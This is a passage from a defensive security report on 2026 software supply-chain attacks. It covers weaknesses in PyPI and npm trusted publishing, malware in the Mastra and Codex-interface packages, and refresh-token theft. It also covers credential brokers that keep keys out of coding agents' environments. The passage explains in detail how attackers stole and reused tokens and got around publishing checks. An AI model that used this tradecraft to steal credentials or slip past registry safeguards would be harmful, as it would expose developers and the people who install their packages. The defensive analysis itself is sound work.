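The attacker could collect only a limited amount because their webhook.site inbox used the free tier, which accepts at most 100 requests per address and deletes the address after seven days. Read confirmed that the inbox had captured no more than 50 requests.

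The malware sent one request each time it ran, so 50 is also the maximum number of machines whose data reached the attacker. The true number is probably lower, because a machine that started Python several times could have sent several requests, and some requests may have come from security companies studying the malware. The figure fits the estimate of about 200 downloads during the exposure, many of which would have been older versions.

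JFrog also found that the inbox was rejecting new data because of a rate limit, according to KBY Technologies. This should happen only after 100 requests, based on Read's description of the free tier. Neither company has publicly explained the difference. Both findings suggest that the attacker lost some of what the malware sent.

The number of requests is a much weaker guide to the damage at any one company. One request could contain the secrets of 300 processes, dozens of credential files and tokens for 12 Azure services. A request from a build machine with permission to deploy everything could matter more than the other 49 combined. Organisations also can't tell from the number whether their own data was in one of the requests, so every organisation that ran either version has to respond as if it was.

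Anyone who examined the package's code while the inbox was open might have been able to read the victims' credentials. The package contained the inbox's address, and the inbox belonged to no account. The malware only compressed and encoded the stolen data, whereas the LiteLLM malware encrypted its data so that only its operators could open it.

The inbox should have expired by 24 November, seven days after the attack. Even a managed identity token captured on the inbox's last day would have stopped working by 25 November. A password or permanent key in the same request could still work in December if its owner hadn't changed it.

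## Publishing packages without a stored token

A thief who steals the upload token for a popular package can reach everyone who installs the next release, whereas a database password stolen from an agent exposes one company. Attackers stole such an upload token from LiteLLM's CI pipeline in March. Trusted publishing removes the need to store one. The package registry verifies the CI job that makes a release and gives it a token that lasts for minutes. PyPI introduced the method in 2023 and npm in July 2025. It works well against the theft of stored tokens, but three cases from 2026 show attacks it doesn't prevent.

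### What the registry records and checks

A maintainer logs in to PyPI once and names the GitHub owner, the repository, the workflow file and, optionally, the GitHub environment that may publish the project. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) points out that all of this is public, so the maintainer has no secret to give the CI provider. PyPI also looks up and stores the owner's permanent GitHub ID, because someone else can take the owner's username after the owner gives it up.

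Each release then follows the same steps, according to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*:

1. The release job gets an OIDC token from GitHub and sends it to PyPI.
2. PyPI checks GitHub's signature on the token.
3. PyPI compares the token's claims, including the owner's ID, with the publishers that projects have registered.
4. If one matches, PyPI returns an upload token that works for 15 minutes.

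The upload token covers every project with a matching record, so someone who steals one from a workflow shared by five packages can upload to all five. PyPI issues its own token instead of accepting the OIDC token directly because PyPI tokens start with a fixed prefix that GitHub's scanners recognise, which lets PyPI revoke leaked ones automatically.

npm works in much the same way. npm's *trusted publishers* describes the setup for GitHub Actions, GitLab and CircleCI, and only for runners that those companies host. A company that publishes from its own runners still needs a token. So does a job that installs private packages, although a read-only token is enough for that.

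If an upload token expires minutes after the release, a thief can't later find a working copy in a secrets store or an old log. npm's documentation overstates this protection by saying that these tokens "cannot be extracted or reused". PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for trusted publishing warns that anyone who intercepts an OIDC token can exchange it for an upload token until it expires. PyPI is designed to accept each OIDC token only once, but an audit described by Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation security project, found a brief gap in that check. If the OIDC token lasts ten minutes and the upload token lasts 15, a thief has at most 25 minutes, which is enough time to upload a package.

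### Adoption and the limits on older tokens

About 45,000 PyPI projects had set up trusted publishing by November 2025, according to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025). The share of files uploaded this way rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025. Total uploads also grew, from 241,000 files a month to 377,000, so the number uploaded in other ways still rose, from roughly 217,000 to 280,000.

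Adoption on npm is harder to judge. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) reports that the supported CI providers cover "a large majority of npm publishers", but that figure counts everyone who could use the method. Outside counts use small samples and don't agree well. *I audited the top 50 npm packages* found provenance, a signed record of where a package was built, on only six of the 50 most-downloaded packages in April 2026. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* looked at only 27 packages and misdates npm's launch of the feature to 2023, so its count deserves little weight.

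npm has meanwhile restricted its long-lived tokens. In October 2025, GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that new tokens able to publish would last seven days by default and 90 at most, where there had been no maximum. That December npm revoked its older "classic" tokens, which gave broad access to an account.

These limits protect less against a thief who uses a token quickly. TeamPCP probably held LiteLLM's token for less than five days before using it. If a thief steals a token at a random point in its life and waits five days to use it, a 90-day token has a 94% chance of still working, and a seven-day token has a 29% chance.

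Later changes reduced what a stolen token can do. Many CI jobs use npm tokens that skip two-factor authentication, since no person is there to complete it. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced that these tokens can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change trusted publishing settings. Previously, a thief could use one to take over the account. According to The Hacker News' *npm 12 disables install scripts* (2026), npm also plans to stop these tokens from publishing directly and only let them submit releases for human approval. Akeyless, which sells an alternative to stored credentials, gives January 2027 as the deadline.

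An ordinary PyPI token works until someone revokes it. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for any release more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). This stops a thief with a stolen token from adding a malicious file to a version that people have trusted for years, but the thief can still publish a new version.

### durabletask: the old route left open

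On 19 May 2026, an attacker published three malicious versions of durabletask within 35 minutes. Durabletask is a Microsoft package for building long-running workflows in Python, with over 400,000 downloads a month. No release workflow ran that day, and the GitHub repository had no tags for the new versions.

SafeDep concluded that the attacker had stolen the project's PyPI token, which was stored as a secret on GitHub. Kurmi (2026), in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*, also considers a compromised maintainer account possible. Nobody has established how the theft happened, but three workflows shared the token, including an experimental one that ran on every push to any branch except main.

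If SafeDep is right, the long-lived credential was the PyPI token. The project had not set up trusted publishing, so short-lived tokens prevented nothing. Kurmi writes that trusted publishing would have stopped uploads from outside the pipeline, but this is true only if the maintainers had also deleted the old token, because PyPI and npm both accept ordinary tokens alongside trusted publishing. On npm, a maintainer can turn off ordinary tokens in the package's settings. On PyPI, maintainers should delete the old tokens once trusted publishing works.

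Even that would not have helped if the attacker controlled a maintainer's PyPI account, because they could have created a new token or registered their own workflow as a trusted publisher. PyPI attaches trusted publishers to projects rather than to user accounts, so the attacker's publisher would have kept working after the project removed the compromised account, until someone reviewed the project's publishers and removed it.

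### AsyncAPI: a genuine pipeline and an unauthorised commit

AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing message-based software, already used trusted publishing when an attacker released five malicious versions of its npm packages on 14 July 2026. The attack began with a pull request at about 05:09 UTC, according to Microsoft. A workflow for previewing documentation processed the attacker's code with the project's privileges, the same kind of mistake that had exposed Trivy in February. Someone had tested this weakness in April, and a fix proposed in May was still under review when the attack happened.

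The attacker then used the project's bot account to push commits to branches from which AsyncAPI publishes. The pushes started the normal release workflows, which obtained valid tokens from npm and published the malware between about 07:10 and 08:30.

The long-lived credential was probably the bot's personal access token. Microsoft states as fact in its summary that the token was stolen through the preview workflow, but is more careful in its detailed account. The public log shows that the workflow processed the malicious commit, but not that it exposed a credential.

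If the attacker took the token in that run, a shorter token lifetime could have mattered. The run started at 05:11 and the first surviving release run started at 07:05, so a GitHub App token issued for the preview job would have expired about an hour before the release run. The attacker could have responded by working faster or by opening another pull request.

Trusted publishing denied the attacker an upload token they could keep. They had to publish through AsyncAPI's workflows, which left commits and workflow records for investigators, and they needed continued access to GitHub. But npm checks only which repository and workflow a request comes from. Both were genuine, so npm could not detect that the commit lacked a maintainer's authorisation.

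On 1 June, attackers used a maintainer's account to push a fake release workflow to short-lived branches of Red Hat repositories, then published more than 30 packages containing a credential-stealing worm (Proulx, 2026, *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*). npm's trusted publishing record names a workflow file but has no field for a branch, so npm accepted a file with the right name on any branch, not just a release branch.

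### The npm naming flaw: a record that outlived its owner

On 13 October 2026, news outlets reported that the security company Bloom Security had found a flaw in npm's trusted publishing. npm identified the trusted repository by name and did not check the permanent repository and owner IDs that GitHub also puts in every OIDC token. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, an attacker could register the old name, add a workflow file with the expected filename and receive a token to publish the maintainer's package.

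Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. The count excludes popular repository names that GitHub has permanently retired. Bloom also carried out the attack on a package of its own. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that it is unknown whether any attacker used the flaw.

The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm ignored the IDs only until the first successful publish from the repository. It quotes Bloom's researcher, Golan Myers, describing the same limit, so its account is better supported than Zorz's article, which gives the impression that npm never checked the IDs. The exposed packages were therefore those whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but never used it from the named repository,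 and this unfinished move to a safer method had given attackers a new way in.

In this case, the trust record was long-lived and remained valid after the repository's name became available, even though there was no long-lived credential to steal. The upload token's short life offered no protection, because an attacker could run the workflow again to get another.

GitHub released a fix on 2 October, 118 days after Bloom's report. A new trust record now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes through it, and the first publish ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub told Zorz that expired records can't authorise publishing, which should protect the packages Bloom found.

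Boost Security reports that Tal Skverer had already disclosed the risk of recycled GitHub names in February 2025. PyPI avoids this risk for GitHub projects by storing the owner's ID, but for GitLab projects it checks only the name. According to PyPI's documentation, if someone deletes a GitLab account or group, whoever takes over the name could still publish.

### What valid provenance shows

All five malicious AsyncAPI versions had valid provenance, a record of the repository, commit and workflow that produced a package. npm adds this record automatically when a GitHub or GitLab job uses trusted publishing to release a public package from a public repository. PyPI has a similar system, based on the keyless signing that LiteLLM adopted in November.

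A valid signature proves that whoever built the package had access to that workflow's identity at the time. It also lets users detect changes made to the package after the build. It does not show whether the person who pushed the commit was entitled to, or whether anyone reviewed it. AsyncAPI's provenance was accurate, because the real workflow had built the packages from the commits listed in it. PyPI calls these signed records attestations, and its *Security model and considerations* explains that an attestation shows "where a PyPI package came from, but not whether you should trust it".

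Users therefore need their own rule about which origins to accept. How much such a rule would have helped depends on the case:

| Case | What provenance showed | Check that could have raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| durabletask | Nothing, because no release had any | Requiring provenance, if genuine releases had carried it |
| Red Hat | A throwaway branch | Accepting only the main branch |
| AsyncAPI | The correct repository and workflow | Finding out whether a maintainer had approved the commit |
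| npm naming flaw | A repository with the expected name | Comparing the repository's permanent ID |

Proulx found that nobody had checked the branch in the Red Hat case, so the public evidence protected no one. For AsyncAPI, a user would have needed information from outside the provenance record. The record still helped afterwards by identifying the exact commits investigators had to examine.

### Approval, protected environments and separate jobs

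The next table compares how well five controls would have blocked a malicious release by each route.

| Control | durabletask | AsyncAPI | npm naming flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing stored upload tokens | Yes, if the attacker used one | No | No |
| Human approval at the registry | Yes, but PyPI doesn't offer it | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub environment with a required reviewer | No | Probably | No |
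| Separate build and publish jobs | No | No | No |
| Waiting a day before installing | Yes | Probably | Only if someone spotted the malware in time |

npm's version of human approval, staged publishing, became generally available in May 2026. The CI job uploads a release to a holding area, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. *two factor authentication across package registries* (2026) notes that this applies whichever kind of token uploaded the release. An OIDC token can't approve anything, so the AsyncAPI attacker would have needed a maintainer's npm login as well as the bot's GitHub token.

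According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), new trust records allow staging by default, and maintainers must choose to allow direct publishing. npm set records created before 20 May to direct publishing only, so those projects need to change their settings to get this protection.

The main drawback of staging is that a person has to be available for every release. Someone who approves several a day may also stop looking closely. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to publish faster in the week of the October attack. The evidence for staging comes from how these attacks worked, since GitHub's July review of its recent security changes gave no count of blocked releases (GitHub, 2026).

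PyPI has no equivalent yet, although Python developers began discussing one in June. PyPI projects can instead require approval on GitHub by naming a protected environment in the trust record. Scientific Python's *SPEC 8* recommends that scientific software projects have a second member of the release team review each publishing run. An environment can also restrict which branches may publish, which would have closed the gap in the Red Hat case.

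Someone with an owner's account can remove such rules, as LiteLLM pointed out after it was attacked in October. An attacker exploiting the npm naming flaw would own the replacement repository and could create an environment there with no reviewers.

The OpenJS Foundation's *publishing securely on npm* advises maintainers of security-sensitive packages to wait until trusted publishing's controls mature before adopting it. It recommends that small, critical projects publish by hand with two-factor authentication. Staged publishing addresses much of this concern because a person still checks each release, but maintainers don't have to build it on a laptop that may carry malware.

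As with cloud logins, running the build and publish steps in separate jobs keeps malware in the build from requesting a token. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes such an attack on the npm package openapi-react-query-codegen. Any GitHub user could start the package's prerelease workflow, which installed code from an outsider's pull request in a job that could also request publishing tokens. npm now rejects OIDC tokens from jobs started by a GitHub comment.

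PyPI recommends a publishing job with only two steps, which fetch the finished files from the build job and upload them. The main drawback is a slightly longer workflow file. npm's example for GitHub installs dependencies, builds, tests and publishes in a single job, so if a project copies it, any of its build dependencies could publish the package. Separating the jobs doesn't help if the source code is already malicious, as it was at AsyncAPI.

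### Waiting before installing

A cooldown on new releases protects users however the attacker published the malware. After the AsyncAPI attack, Microsoft recommended npm's cooldown, the minimum release age setting. The first download Microsoft observed of the malicious stable version came 19 minutes after publication. Turning off install scripts, as npm 12 does by default, would not have helped, because the malware ran when a program loaded the package.

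Waiting only helps if someone finds the malware in that time, but security companies scan new packages without waiting for a victim. Amazon's vulnerability service published a warning about durabletask 28 minutes after the first upload, and Microsoft confirmed that it had withdrawn all three versions within an hour and 45 minutes. A one-day wait would have been enough to avoid them. Malware that scanners don't recognise, or that stays inactive for a week, could go undetected past Dependabot's three-day cooldown.

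Dependabot's cooldown applies only to the non-security updates it proposes, not to packages that an AI coding agent installs directly. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine (Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*). To cover those installations, a company has to set a cooldown in the package manager on each machine or in a private registry that all the machines use.

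## Mastra and Codex: theft from developers' machines

Developers install npm packages on their own computers as well as on CI runners, and two attacks in mid-2026 reached those computers. In June, attackers added malware to Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents in TypeScript. The malware stayed on the machine and took commands from a server. A month earlier, an unofficial interface for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had begun sending out its users' login tokens. One of these tokens could obtain new ones, so the expiry of the others gave little protection.

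### Mastra: a clean package, then a malicious update

The day before, at 07:05 UTC on 16 June, the attackers published a fake dependency called easy-day-js. It was a working copy of the date library dayjs, which has about 57 million downloads a week, and it listed dayjs's author, homepage and repository as its own. The first version contained nothing malicious. At 01:01 the next morning, the attackers released version 1.11.22, which added a script that ran on installation.

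They then used a hijacked npm account to republish Mastra's packages with easy-day-js as a new dependency. The poisoned packages required version 1.11.21, the clean one, or any later compatible version. npm normally installs the newest compatible version, which was 1.11.22. Anyone who checked the version named in the packages' settings would have found only genuine date code.

The Hacker News' *144 Mastra npm Packages Compromised via Hijacked Contributor Account* (2026) gives the usual count of 144 compromised packages, while Makari, in *Over 140 popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack*, counted 141. Likhith (2026), in *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack*, found that the packages were published over 88 minutes, about one every 37 seconds, and concluded that a script published them. Together the packages had more than 1.1 million downloads a week.

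The account belonged to a former Mastra contributor, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Over 140 Mastra npm packages compromised in supply chain attack*. RH-ISAC's *144 Mastra npm Packages Compromised Through Maintainer Phishing Attack* (2026) says the attackers gained access to it through phishing. Mastra already used trusted publishing, and Microsoft (2026) found that all earlier versions of the main package had come from the project's GitHub pipeline, while someone had uploaded the poisoned one by hand. Trusted publishing didn't prevent this because the old account could still publish directly. If Mastra had removed the account's publishing rights when the contributor left, the attackers could not have used it to publish Mastra packages.

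### What the Mastra malware did

The installation script ran even if the developer's program never loaded Mastra. It downloaded a second program, started it as a hidden background process and deleted itself. The second program set itself to start at every login on Windows, macOS and Linux, under names that resembled a common Node.js tool. It then checked the attackers' server for commands at regular intervals.

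According to Microsoft's analysis, this program collected the browser history and a list of installed and running programs, and checked the browsers for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions. The analysis doesn't list any automatic theft of API keys, although Likhith had guessed on the day of the attack that the program would collect environment variables, where Mastra developers often keep model and cloud keys. The attackers could still run any command, so victims have to assume that every credential the user could read was exposed. On some valuable targets, the attackers added a second backdoor and a Windows service with full system rights.

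On 19 June, Microsoft attributed the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly steals cryptocurrency. It based this on servers and methods that matched the group's earlier campaigns. The attack also targeted wallets, which is consistent with the group's focus on cryptocurrency. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links the same group, with medium confidence, to attacks on the npm packages axios, debug and chalk. In all three, the attackers gained access by deceiving a maintainer, similar to the phishing reported at Mastra.

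### A useful Codex tool that stole logins

The npm package codexui-android lets developers control Codex from a web page, including on a phone. Its first version appeared on 10 April 2026. It worked, its author kept improving it, and it reached about 29,000 downloads a week, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Eriksen of Aikido, in *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens*, found that the codexui-android package was clean for about a month before new versions began to steal logins, and wrote that the theft also lasted about a month. *The codexui-android Supply Chain Attack* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the change to about 10 May and the disclosure to 27 May, which would mean the theft lasted about two and a half weeks. The package was still available on 2 June.

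The theft code was only in the built package on npm, never in the public GitHub repository, so a developer who carefully read the repository would have found nothing wrong. Requiring provenance would have made this harder, because the author would have had to put the code in the repository or have the public build fetch it from elsewhere.

Each time the tool started, the hidden code read the file where Codex can save its login and sent the contents to a server. The server's address began with "sentry", the name of an error-reporting service that the tool used, so the traffic looked routine.

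Two Android apps from the same developer, one with more than 50,000 installs and the other with more than 10,000, ran the same package. They downloaded its newest version from npm when they started, so inspecting the apps alone would probably have found nothing. There were fewer victims than installs or downloads, because the code sent data only when it found a saved login.

The author first wrote that they had lost access to their npm account. They later replaced this with a statement that they were investigating and had started removing the functionality. They also said they had shared no credentials with third parties. The Hacker News pointed out that the author didn't explain why the tool needed the tokens. The X profile linked to the author includes the domain that received the tokens, so a hijacked npm account is a less likely explanation.

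### Access tokens and refresh tokens

The stolen file held an access token, a refresh token, an ID token that describes the user, and an account identifier. Codex receives these when a developer signs in with a ChatGPT account. It sends the access token with each request to prove that the user has signed in. It sends the refresh token only to OpenAI's login server, which returns a new access token so that the developer doesn't have to sign in again when the old one expires.

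Suppose an access token lasts one hour and the refresh token lasts 90 days. A thief who copies both when they are new can refresh just before the 90 days end, which gives them access for up to 90 days and one hour. Cutting the access token's lifetime to five minutes would shorten that by only 55 minutes, because almost all of it comes from the refresh token's lifetime.

A one-day token without a refresh token would therefore be much safer to lose than this pair. For automated Codex jobs, OpenAI's *Access tokens* page describes similar tokens that the owner can revoke, with a custom expiry as short as one day.

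The Codex refresh token probably can expire, although Eriksen wrote that it "doesn't expire". OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* lists an expired refresh token among the reasons a login may stop renewing, and the code change *Improved token refresh handling to address "Re-connecting" behavior (#6231)* has a separate error message for that case. But OpenAI's guide doesn't say how long the token lasts, so a victim shouldn't wait for it to expire.

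The access token also seems to last a long time. According to the guide, Codex renews its tokens once the last renewal is about eight days old. OpenAI's Codex sign-in documentation says Codex renews them before they expire, which suggests that an access token lasts more than a week.

The IETF, which sets internet standards, recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use. This ends forgotten logins, but a thief can keep a stolen token valid by using it regularly.

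### When thief and owner both refresh

In its January 2025 guidance on OAuth security, the IETF says that if a program can't keep a secret of its own, such as a tool installed on a laptop, the login server must either tie the refresh token to a key held by one copy of the program or use refresh-token rotation. With rotation, the server issues a new refresh token with every new access token and cancels the old one, but remembers that the two belong to the same login. If anyone presents the old token again, the server treats this as a sign of theft and cancels the current token as well. This is called reuse detection.

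Suppose malware copies refresh token R1 from a developer whose Codex renewed its tokens three days ago. Both the thief and the developer now hold R1.

If the thief refreshes first, the server gives them R2 and cancels R1. The developer notices nothing for about five days, because Codex still has a working access token. When Codex then presents R1, the server detects the reuse. It can't distinguish the thief from the developer, so it cancels R2, and the developer has to sign in again. The thief can't refresh any more, but their last access token may work until it expires.

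If Codex refreshes first, the developer gets R2. When the thief tries R1, the server rejects it and cancels R2. The developer has to sign in again, and the thief has only the access token they stole.

Reuse detection fails if the developer's copy of Codex never refreshes again, perhaps because the developer has stopped using it. Nobody then presents a used token, so the thief can keep refreshing. Philippe De Ryck described this weakness on the IETF's OAuth mailing list in 2020. A thief can also stop the legitimate refreshes deliberately. *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications* (Parecki, De Ryck and Waite) explains that malicious code in a web application could copy the application's tokens and then delete them. The user would sign in again and receive an unrelated set, and only the thief would still hold the first set.

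Codex refresh tokens appear to work only once. The code change *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server (#11802)* responds to users who saw a message that their refresh token "was already used". This shows that tokens are replaced after use, but not that OpenAI also cancels the newer token. Without that step, a thief who refreshed first would keep access while the developer was locked out, and a new sign-in would not necessarily remove the thief.

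The change dealt with errors that arose in ordinary use when two copies of Codex on one machine held the same token. Lucid's *Avoiding false positives in OAuth 2.0 refresh token theft detection* (2023) describes the same problem in web applications, where two browser tabs refresh the same token at the same time and trigger theft detection. A developer who sees the message therefore has little reason to suspect theft.

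Some servers reduce false alarms with a grace period. By default, go-oidc-provider keeps accepting the old token for 60 seconds and returns the same new token each time (*Refresh tokens*). A thief who refreshes within that minute gets a copy of the new token without triggering an alarm. The thief and the owner then hold the same token, so the server can still detect the theft at a later refresh.

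### Why a laptop is harder to protect than a CI job

A CI job can authenticate with an OIDC token, but no platform issues one for the tools on a laptop. A company can give the laptop a certificate, but the certificate doesn't distinguish Codex from a malicious package running under the same account. Most tools therefore have the developer sign in through a browser, then save a refresh token so the developer doesn't have to sign in again.

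A laptop also lasts for years, so malware can stay on it until someone finds it, while GitHub discards its hosted runners after each job. A developer's account usually holds logins for source code, cloud services, package registries, email and several AI tools, whereas a well-designed CI job has only the credentials for its own task.

Network restrictions are also easier to apply in CI than on developers' machines. A build job may need a dozen addresses, but a developer visits new sites all day, so a strict list would soon interfere with their work. Likhith installed a poisoned Mastra package on a runner that could contact only approved addresses. The runner blocked the download of the second program, which stopped the attack.

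Token theft is also harder to detect on a laptop. A message quoted in the OAuth mailing list thread *Refresh tokens* argues that the user and the software usually have to spot token theft from a personal device, since no security staff are watching. The reply points out that a thief has to contact the login server at every refresh, which gives the server a chance to detect the theft. That is an advantage over a stolen permanent key, but it depends on the server recognising the thief's request as unusual.

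Developers who copy a saved Codex login from a laptop to CI also expose it to theft there. OpenAI's guide explains how to do this on a trusted runner and store the renewed tokens after each job. OpenAI recommends API keys for most automation and warns against using this method for public repositories. Anyone who steals the copied file from a runner gets a refresh token that can remain valid long after the job ends.

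### Malware that waits for the next token

The Codex package sent out the whole login file every time it started. If Codex had renewed its tokens since the last theft, the thief received the new ones, including the new refresh token. The thief could store each set and use the latest after the developer stopped working. Parecki and colleagues call this "persistent token theft" and conclude that it defeats both short token lifetimes and refresh token rotation. They were writing about web applications, but the same reasoning applies to a laptop.

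A backdoor like Mastra's gives an attacker even more freedom, because it can keep copying new sessions until someone removes it. Suppose it arrived on 17 June and the developer found it on 1 July. If the developer opened an eight-hour cloud session every morning, the attacker could have copied each one. One-hour sessions would have helped little, because the malware could have copied those too.

Malware can use a signed-in command-line tool to list files or download a repository without copying a token, and the service receives what looks like a normal request from the developer's own machine. The malware may also be able to start a new login if the browser is still signed in. Parecki and colleagues describe a web version of this, in which malicious code quietly obtains its own set of tokens, unconnected to the ones the application holds.

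The security company Corgea warns that uninstalling the Codex tool is not enough and that users must also revoke their refresh tokens and sessions from a trusted device. Signing in again on a machine that is still infected could give the thief new tokens.

Removing easy-day-js would not have removed the program it had already installed. On Windows, the second backdoor started separately and downloaded its code again at each login, so deleting the first program would not have stopped the second. Rebuilding the machine is again the safer choice.

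### What the available defences stop

| Defence | Mastra | Codex interface |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking install scripts | Stops the malware from starting | No effect |
| Waiting a day before installing new releases | Avoids the poisoned packages | Little effect |
| Keeping logins in the system keychain | Makes some logins harder to copy | Protects against this version |
| Binding tokens to a hardware key | Prevents use of copied tokens elsewhere | Prevents use of copied tokens elsewhere |

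After the Mastra attack, Microsoft recommended blocking install scripts, and npm 12 now blocks them by default. Some packages need these scripts, for example to compile part of their code, so developers have to approve exceptions. The Codex theft code ran when the user started the tool, so no installation setting would have stopped it.

Security companies reported the Mastra attack on the day it happened, so a one-day cooldown would have been enough. The Codex interface stole logins for at least two weeks before Aikido's disclosure, far longer than the usual cooldown of one to three days. AWS has seen other attackers maintain useful packages for weeks or months before adding anything harmful. Pinning a version from before the malicious code was added would have protected Codex users, but only until they upgraded.

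Codex can save its login in a plain text file or in the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords and tokens. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Authentication* (2026) lists macOS Keychain and Windows Credential Manager among the options. The theft code read only the file, so it would have found nothing on a machine that used the keychain and had no old copy of the file. An "auto" setting falls back to the file if there is no keychain, so developers who want to be sure they are using the keychain need to select it explicitly.

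Future malware could try to read the login from the keychain instead. macOS can require the user's approval before an unfamiliar program reads an entry. On Windows and many Linux desktops, another program running under the same account can usually read entries once the user has logged in. A keychain also can't stop a malicious Codex interface from misusing the login through Codex itself, since the user installed the interface to control Codex.

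Binding a token to a key, as Google Cloud can do for agents, gives stronger protection against copying. In one method, called DPoP, the program signs each request with a private key. If the key is in a security chip that doesn't release it, a thief can't use the copied token on another computer. A developer can use this method only if both the tool and the service support it.

Malware on the laptop can still use the chip to sign requests while the machine is running. If it can start a new login, it can also bind the new tokens to the attacker's own key. Requiring a touch or fingerprint for each new login would stop malware from logging in silently, but the malware could still use a session that is already open.

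Many developers already own a hardware security key for signing in to websites. The key does not work on a fake site, so it could have stopped the kind of phishing reported at Mastra if the npm account had required one. But the key protects only the sign-in. Unless the service also binds the tokens it issues afterwards, malware can copy the refresh token from the disk and use it without the key.

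## Keeping keys outside the agent's environment

An agent can use a key without being able to read it. A credential broker is a separate service that holds the real keys and either uses them on the agent's behalf or issues limited tokens. In the simplest arrangement, the agent sends a request without a key to a proxy, which adds the key and forwards the request. Malware inside the agent can also send requests through the proxy, but it has no key to copy and use later from another computer.

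### A Git push from Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run on a developer's own computer or in a cloud session. Each cloud session gets a fresh virtual machine (VM), an isolated computer simulated in software, with a clone of the developer's repository. Claude installs packages and runs commands there, so a malicious dependency would run there too. But according to Anthropic's guide to cloud sessions, the developer's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on the company's servers and never enter the VM.

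Suppose Claude fixes a bug and pushes the change. The Git program in the VM presents a limited credential to Anthropic's GitHub proxy. The proxy verifies this credential, swaps it for the developer's real GitHub token and forwards the push to GitHub. The proxy adds the real token only after the request has left the VM.

The VM's environment variable for the GitHub token contains the placeholder text "proxy-injected", and the proxy substitutes the real credentials in outgoing requests. The malware in Microsoft's agent package collected variables with TOKEN in their names, so in this VM it would have collected the placeholder.

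The proxy answers API requests only for repositories attached to the session, and it rejects pushes that delete a branch or add a tag. It does not limit which branches a push can update. InfoQ (2025) reported at the product's launch that the proxy allowed pushes only to the configured branch, so descriptions from that time overstate the protection. In its current guide to cloud environments, Anthropic tells customers to restrict branches with GitHub's own rules.

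For other services, developers can store a key as a "network secret" and list the hosts that should receive it. A second proxy, outside the VM, adds the key to requests to those hosts. It never adds keys to requests to npm's registry, so malware can't use a network secret to publish an npm package. The feature works only with services that accept connections from the internet, and companies that run the sessions on their own machines can't use it.

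Developers can also undo the protection by putting a GitHub token in the environment's settings. The token then enters the VM unchanged, and any command can read it.

### What hostile code in the session can do

A malicious package in such a session can read the whole repository and push to any branch the developer can update, unless GitHub's rules block the push. A pushed branch may start a CI job that holds secrets the VM never had, which is roughly how the October attacker got two LiteLLM engineers' tokens. Keeping the GitHub token out of the VM therefore does little good if any branch can start a job with production secrets.

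Malware can copy the limited Git credential, but GitHub would not accept it. Its value to a thief depends on how long it lasts and whether the proxy accepts it from elsewhere.

With a network secret, malware can do whatever the key permits at the listed hosts, including deleting customer records if the key allows it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) scores eight threats before and after adding a broker, on a scale up to 25. The risk of finding a key in the running environment fell from 20 to 4, but the risk from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the judgements of researchers who work for a company that sells a broker, but the difference makes sense because a broker doesn't change what a key allows.

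A broker can impose limits that the service doesn't offer. For example, the agent that handles bug reports also looks up customers in a database. If the database password is in the agent's environment, malware there could copy every record. A broker could instead hold the password and offer the agent one function, which returns a single customer's record, at most 60 times an hour. Malware that ran for eight hours could then collect at most 480 records. It could not change any, and it would have no password to use afterwards.

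### How the proxy gets to see the request

The proxy has to read a request before it can add a key, but most services use HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between the program and the service. An ordinary network proxy sees only an encrypted stream. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment describes three ways around this:

- Claude Code has a setting for the address of the model service. A company can point it at its own proxy, which receives the requests unencrypted and adds the model key.
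- A proxy can decrypt all of the agent's traffic, add keys and encrypt it again. The agent's machine must trust a certificate issued by the proxy, and the company has to manage that certificate.
- The agent can call a custom tool that runs outside its environment and makes the authenticated request itself. This also suits databases, which usually don't use HTTP.

Some programs ignore proxy settings and connect directly, so the environment should have no route out except through the proxy. Otherwise, the company's limits on destinations won't apply to those programs.

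The broker can run in a second container beside each agent, as it does in the healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026). The paper reports that the company had previously found credentials in shell settings, `.env` files and configuration files that every user on the machine could read. After the change, the agent's container held no credentials. The second container also limits the rate, size and destination of requests.

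Kenney and colleagues tested whether their company's broker kept keys out of reach of code running in its sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code. They gave the code access to GitHub but no token. The code could make an authenticated GitHub request, but it found no key in its environment variables or in 12 common credential locations. No key appeared in the responses from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and the code couldn't reach the cloud metadata services. All 16 checks gave the expected result, but this was a small test by the vendor, and it didn't cover redirects, which might send a key to the wrong server.

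One connection in the test failed because the broker was set to send the key in a header, while the service required it in the web address. The broker disclosed nothing, but the agent couldn't use the service. After such a failure, a developer in a hurry may put the key back in an environment variable.

### What a secrets manager changes

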